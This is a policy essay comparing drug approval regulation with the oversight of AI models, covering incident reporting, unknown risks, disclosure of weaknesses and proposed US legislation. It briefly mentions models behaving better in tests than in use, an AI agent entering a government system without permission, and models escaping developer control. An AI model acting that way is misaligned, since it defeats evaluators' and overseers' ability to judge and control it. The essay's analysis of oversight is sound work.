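If developers had to get approval for each use, most of the uses people have found would not exist, or would have taken years to arrive. Doctors find many new uses for drugs because they see patients whom drug companies had not thought of. Similarly, users of AI models can find new uses because developers can't know every problem that a tax accountant, a teacher or a hospital clerk faces. Coglianese and Crum cite one count of more than 1,300 nonmilitary uses of AI in the US federal government alone by 2023, though the count includes specialized systems as well as general-purpose models.

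Outsiders also find methods that help other people who use AI models. Step-by-step prompting was free to adopt, and anyone with access to a large model could benefit at once. A university department can add tools to a model for a small fraction of the cost of building the model. Davidson and colleagues mention a company that uses such methods to automate accounting work. By contrast, a new use for a cheap generic drug may go decades without a sponsor, as has happened with methotrexate.

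Open testing can also improve safety. Carlini's message corrected a published score of 42 percent within days, showing anyone who had relied on it that the model was much more capable. When a researcher reports a dangerous ability, the developer can strengthen its safeguards and regulators can reconsider the risk, which they can't do if only an attacker knows of it. However, a public report can also tell other attackers what to try.

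The same low cost and wide access help people who want to do harm. Davidson and colleagues distinguish a general improvement, which could turn a model into an agent that writes phishing emails, from a narrow one, such as connecting a model to robotic equipment that makes chemicals. A developer that tested only the original model would have missed both. Some of these additions are hard to classify. A prompt reveals an ability the model already had, while a search engine or several weeks of further training may give it a new one. The distinction matters for deciding who is responsible, though the harm to the victim is much the same either way.

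Many harmless new uses of AI models are never checked to see whether they work. People who have had good results from a chatbot are more likely to recommend it than people who gave up. It is easy to find out whether a model can write a lesson plan, but finding out whether pupils learn more from the plan requires comparing classes. A drug company must run trials before advertising a new use, whereas an AI developer can usually promote one after only a demonstration, although laws against deceptive advertising still apply.

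Coglianese and Crum doubt that fixed rules can cover so many uses. They prefer management-based regulation, in which the law requires developers and users to identify their own risks, plan for them and keep checking. This leaves room to respond to uses discovered later and gives the work to the people with the most information. It also relies on companies to look for problems that could cost them money, and on regulators with enough skilled staff to notice when companies don't. A company could follow its plan and still miss an ability that its testers don't know how to bring out. To reduce that risk, the plan would have to include retesting released models whenever someone publishes a better testing method.

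## Assumptions of drug safety that AI models do not meet

Drug regulators can make sense of reports about a medicine partly because their approval requirements have already established what the product is, who makes it and what the trials found. Under this system, called approval regulation, a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine the conditions that make approval regulation work and how far the most advanced AI models meet them. They conclude that AI may not meet the conditions yet, though new policies or changes in the industry could alter that.

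### An identifiable product from an identifiable company

Drug regulators track safety by molecule, so they can combine reports from thousands of patients who took the same one. An AI model's risks can change after release, for example when a customer trains it further or connects it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one, or when a finding about one model applies to another. If a hospital's customized chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the fault may lie in the hospital's changes or in the original model, which thousands of other businesses may use.

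Hosted models partly meet this condition, because the developer can number each version and record which one answered a request. Open-weight models mostly don't, since anyone can modify a copy and pass it on under another name.

Regulators also need a rule for which models to cover. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, applied reporting duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), that threshold was just above the computing power used to train the largest model then in use, so the rule covered no existing system. AI Now, an American research group critical of large technology companies, adds that a system's risks depend heavily on where people use it, which computing power doesn't measure.

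AI companies are easier to identify than their products. Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can do it, and Carpenter and Ezell note that OpenAI and Anthropic already had staff responsible for documenting assessments of catastrophic risk. But cheaper training methods could bring in many small developers, and the businesses that adapt models often lack the expertise and inside information to test them properly.

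Drug regulators also get help from doctors, who can decline to prescribe a drug, insurers, who can refuse to pay for it, and injured patients, who can sue. AI Now describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defense when the FDA's own review falls short. Few institutions play that role for AI.

### Risks that testers can measure

Drug testers know many of the harms to look for. Many drugs can damage the liver, for example, and researchers have decades of data on how to detect the damage, how often it occurs and what it leads to. They can therefore estimate how likely a new drug is to damage the liver and weigh that risk against the benefit.

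Carpenter and Ezell describe two ways in which AI differs from drugs. First, regulators may be able to list the possible harms but not assign probabilities to them, a kind of uncertainty the economist Frank Knight wrote about in 1921. For example, a regulator may know that a model could help someone attack a power grid but have no sound basis for estimating the chance. Second, and more fundamentally, there may be harms that nobody has thought of.

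Testers who look for dangerous behavior tend to examine scenarios people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They also warn that training might teach a model to behave better in tests than in ordinary use. But they don't think regulators should adopt the strictest possible rule whenever someone can imagine a disaster. Regulators would also have to consider how people would respond to such a rule.

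In a drug trial, researchers can count injuries directly. AI models partly meet this condition because developers can measure some dangerous abilities, such as how often a model breaks into a practice network with a given set of tools. But developers can't tell from that success rate how many people will try the same thing on a real network, how many will get past the safeguards, or how much damage they will do.

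### Tests and development that regulators can see

A company must submit its plans to the FDA before testing an unapproved drug on people in the United States. Hospitals, ethics boards and outside statisticians also take part, so trials are hard to conduct in secret, and the regulator sees the results at roughly the same time as the company. But an AI developer can run thousands of tests on its own computers without outsiders knowing. Carpenter and Ezell also describe developers' documentation as inconsistent and incomplete.

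Even drug regulators lose track of some studies after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had committed to 85 further studies. By 2013 the companies had fulfilled 26 of those commitments (31 percent) and submitted another 8 studies for review. AI has nothing similar to the more than 60,000 bank examiners that American government agencies employed in 2022.

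Training a new model from scratch requires a large data center, so cloud companies could notice the training run and report it. They would be much less likely to notice someone modifying an existing model, which takes far less computing power.

Regulators also can't easily see development in other countries. Carpenter and Ezell describe the risks of AI models as "highly diffusive and contagious", which makes common international rules more important for AI than for medicines. A bad drug mostly injures patients in the country that approved it, but a model released in one country can help someone attack people in another. Some biological medicines can also spread disease, but infectious disease specialists know many of the warning signs.

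### Harm to people who never used the model

A patient who takes a drug usually gets its benefit and bears its risk, so a regulator can ask whether the benefit outweighs the risk for that person. People with severe multiple sclerosis told the FDA that they would accept natalizumab's risk of a brain infection. But when a criminal uses a chatbot to plan a fraud, the victim gets no benefit from the chatbot and never agreed to the risk.

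This also weakens reporting. The victim may see only a convincing email and not know that a model wrote it, while the criminal knows which model it was but has no reason to report it. A valid drug report must name a suspected product, and many victims of AI misuse could not name one. The developer of a hosted model may find the misuse in its logs, but if the criminal runs an open-weight model on a private computer, investigators may have no access to any logs.

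AI Now raises a related problem with lawful uses, where the "user" of an AI system is often an employer, bank or police force rather than the person it affects. A job applicant may not know that software rejected her, and can't report it or choose another product. Laws could reduce this problem by requiring employers to tell applicants about the software and let them challenge its decisions, but that remedy wouldn't work against criminals.

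Drugs sometimes also harm people other than the patient. Thalidomide injured children whose mothers had taken it, and opioid painkillers have reached people who had no prescription. Regulators responded by restricting who could obtain the drugs. *Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, notes that the FDA concentrates on the risk to life from using a product and covers wider social harms less well. The institute is a British research body that studies data and AI, and the report draws on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts.

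### Warnings that help attackers

Drug regulators can publish a suspected reaction before they are sure of it. If the drug turns out not to cause the reaction, the main harm is that some patients stopped taking it unnecessarily.

Warnings about AI misuse can do more damage than drug warnings because they also reach attackers. Even if a warning leaves out the prompt that unlocks an ability, attackers learn that a method exists and is worth looking for. Software companies have long faced this problem with security flaws. Researchers commonly report a flaw to the company in private, give it time to release a fix, and then publish the details. The same practice can work for a hosted model, but it works poorly for open-weight models because copies people have already downloaded remain vulnerable after publication.

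If a weakness is kept secret, other developers can't check their models for it, and the public can't judge whether a company or government has responded sensibly, as in the dispute over Claude Fable 5. A regulator could publish the affected version, the general type of ability and the date of the fix, and give the working method only to developers and vetted researchers, but it would need staff who could judge each case.

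This problem doesn't apply to every AI harm. A public warning about sycophancy works much like a drug warning, because a user who learns that a chatbot tends to endorse delusions can be more careful with it, and relatives know what to look for.

### Disasters too rare to count

Adverse event reports are useful when a product harms many people one at a time. Suppose a drug kills 1,000 people a year, and AI models create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a million. Both cause an expected 1,000 deaths a year. If 6 percent of the drug deaths are reported, the regulator receives about 60 reports a year. The chance that the AI disaster doesn't happen in ten years is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99 percent.

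Ten years without a disaster would say little about the risk. The equation behind the rule of three gives the highest yearly probability *p* that fits such a record reasonably well:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05

*p* ≈ 0.26

The true risk could be as high as 26 percent a year. Lowering that upper limit to 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 years without a disaster, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

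Near misses supply more data. If an AI agent enters a government computer system without permission and does no damage, investigators can learn how it got in. They still can't calculate how likely a disaster is without knowing what share of such intrusions would lead to one. Insurers estimate hurricane losses by combining records of past storms with models of how storms cause damage, but for the worst AI events there are no past cases to check the models against.

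### How long a model stays on the market

New drugs stay on the market for years, which leaves time to collect reports, run studies and change labels. Hosted models often don't stay available that long.

| Product | Start | End or first safety action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New US drugs approved 2001–2010 | Approval | First safety action, where there was one | Median 4.2 years |
| 22 drugs withdrawn in Canada | Approval | Withdrawal | Median 3.5 years |
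| GPT-4.5, in OpenAI's service for programmers | February 27, 2025 | Retired July 14, 2025 | 4.5 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in Anthropic's service for programmers | February 24, 2025 | Retired February 19, 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-4o, in ChatGPT | May 13, 2024 | Retired February 13, 2026 | 21 months |

Developers usually retire a model because they have a newer one, whether or not the old one has done harm. A study that begins when a model is released may therefore end after the model is retired. Open-weight models have no retirement date because people can keep using their copies.

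The difference in speed matters less for obvious faults. A new drug may take years to reach a million patients, but ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025. At that scale, a fault that affects one user in a million each week affects 800 people, so users can notice an obvious fault within days, as they did with the flattering update.

Slow harms are the main difficulty, because a model may be replaced before they appear. Rofecoxib's extra heart attacks and strokes appeared after 18 months of treatment, longer than two of the three models in the table lasted. Someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot over two years may have used several models in that time. Researchers would have to decide whether those models were similar enough to treat as one exposure, and the answer could depend on whether they were studying flattery, memory or tone of voice.

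### What approval gives a regulator afterward

When a drug goes on sale, the regulator already has a large file on it, including trial results and manufacturing details. The file supplies a baseline, so if a doctor reports liver failure, the regulator can check how often it occurred in the trials and whether the label mentions it. The file can also help outside researchers, as the unpublished trial data on rofecoxib did.

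Approval also gives companies a reason to cooperate later. Patents make the newest drugs the most profitable, and a company that annoys the regulator today may wait longer for its next approval. Carpenter and Ezell consider this a strong incentive even for successful companies. AI Now also regards the power to refuse future products as a deterrent, whereas large technology companies can treat a fine as an ordinary business expense. But it finds that the FDA's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale, and the unfinished studies of drugs approved in 2008 support that view.

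A regulator's threat to refuse a company's next product might work even better with AI developers than with drug companies, because AI developers release new models every few months. But neither the United States nor the EU requires general approval of a model before release, so their regulators have only partial substitutes for this threat.

| What a drug regulator has | United States | European Union |
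|---|---|---|
| A file on the product | Results of voluntary government tests; some reports under state laws | Documents on request; safety reports from developers that follow the Code of Practice |
| A baseline for later reports | Developers' own published assessments | Developers' own assessments |
| Power to refuse the next product | No general power | No general power, though the Commission can order restrictions or withdrawal |

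A White House executive order set up voluntary evaluations of the most advanced models and stated that this was not a licensing system. The Cato Institute argues that the evaluations became a licensing system in practice, because the Fable 5 order showed companies what could happen if they resisted. If so, the government has some of the FDA's leverage without the FDA's rules on evidence and appeals.

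Congress had passed no general AI law by mid-October 2026, but several proposals would give the government clearer powers. Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

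Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Independent evaluators would periodically examine the developer and its most advanced models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

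Regular evaluations would give regulators something like a drug file. But the government would have to show that a model was dangerous, whereas drug law requires the developer to show that a drug is safe. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic would also be helping to write the rules for its own products.

### The case for keeping the drug model

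AI Now argues that parts of the FDA's approach fit AI products with a specific purpose, though it doesn't call for a new agency. Regulators could require a company selling software that ranks job applicants to show that the software picks suitable people and doesn't discriminate. They would set the measures of success in advance, as they do for a drug trial. Developers of the underlying models would have to document them, including the training data, so that the company and the regulator could trace faults.

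This would also produce evidence of benefit, which AI policy has often neglected in favor of risk. But it would cover general chatbots poorly, because millions of people use them directly and companies don't sell them for a single purpose. AI Now accepts that regulators can't list every harm a general-purpose model might cause, and suggests borrowing financial regulators' methods for handling risks to the whole financial system. Carpenter and Ezell's example of the 2008 stress tests shows that those methods can also miss important dangers.

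The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes requiring approval for the general-purpose model itself before a developer releases it widely. Approval requirements would be light at first, with strong duties to share information. Regulators would learn from audits and small supervised releases, and set stricter standards once they had agreed on good tests. The developer would have to provide the evidence of safety.

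The argument for requiring approval before release is strongest for open-weight models, because they cannot be withdrawn afterward. Requiring approval would also create the missing file and baseline. But approved models would need retesting as prompts and tools improved, and officials would have to avoid presenting approval as proof of safety.

The institute also argues that incident reports catch fewer risks than review before sale combined with monitoring afterward. It cites the FDA's database of device reports but gives no direct comparison. The study of recalled AI medical devices partly supports this argument, because about half of the devices appeared in neither of the sources it searched. But the FDA had authorized all of the devices before they went on sale, so review before sale had missed problems too.

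Cost is another objection. The institute acknowledges that clinical trials can cost tens of millions of dollars and that expensive approval favors large companies. It suggests lighter rules for small developers with fewer users. That makes sense for faults whose harm to users grows with use, but a model with few users could still help one of them carry out a serious attack.

The two institutes also differ on funding. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes mandatory fees from AI companies to give regulators a secure budget. AI Now warns that the FDA already depends on fees from the companies it regulates and has to account to them for how it spends the money, which gives them influence over the agency. The choice of funding affects how willing a regulator will be to reject a product from a company that helps pay its staff.

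### The case for starting with reports

Others, such as Gailmard and colleagues, would start with a short list of mandatory reports and extend it with experience. Drug law developed in a similar order. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the US government inspect drugs on the market and remove them, but companies could sell most drugs without approval. Carpenter and Ezell see this as evidence that governments can learn from lighter rules how to write better ones. European drug regulators also began with looser standards than the Americans and later moved toward the American standards.

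In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing its solvent, which was poisonous, and the medicine killed more than 100 people. The government could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug.

Reporting could work in this way for faults that many users notice and developers can fix, such as a chatbot that flatters people. It would also help regulators develop a shared vocabulary and learn which details matter. But a reporting law alone would give them little to compare the reports with and no way to stop a dangerous model before release. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI events could be hard to recover from, so a government might not be able to learn from them as Congress did in 1938.
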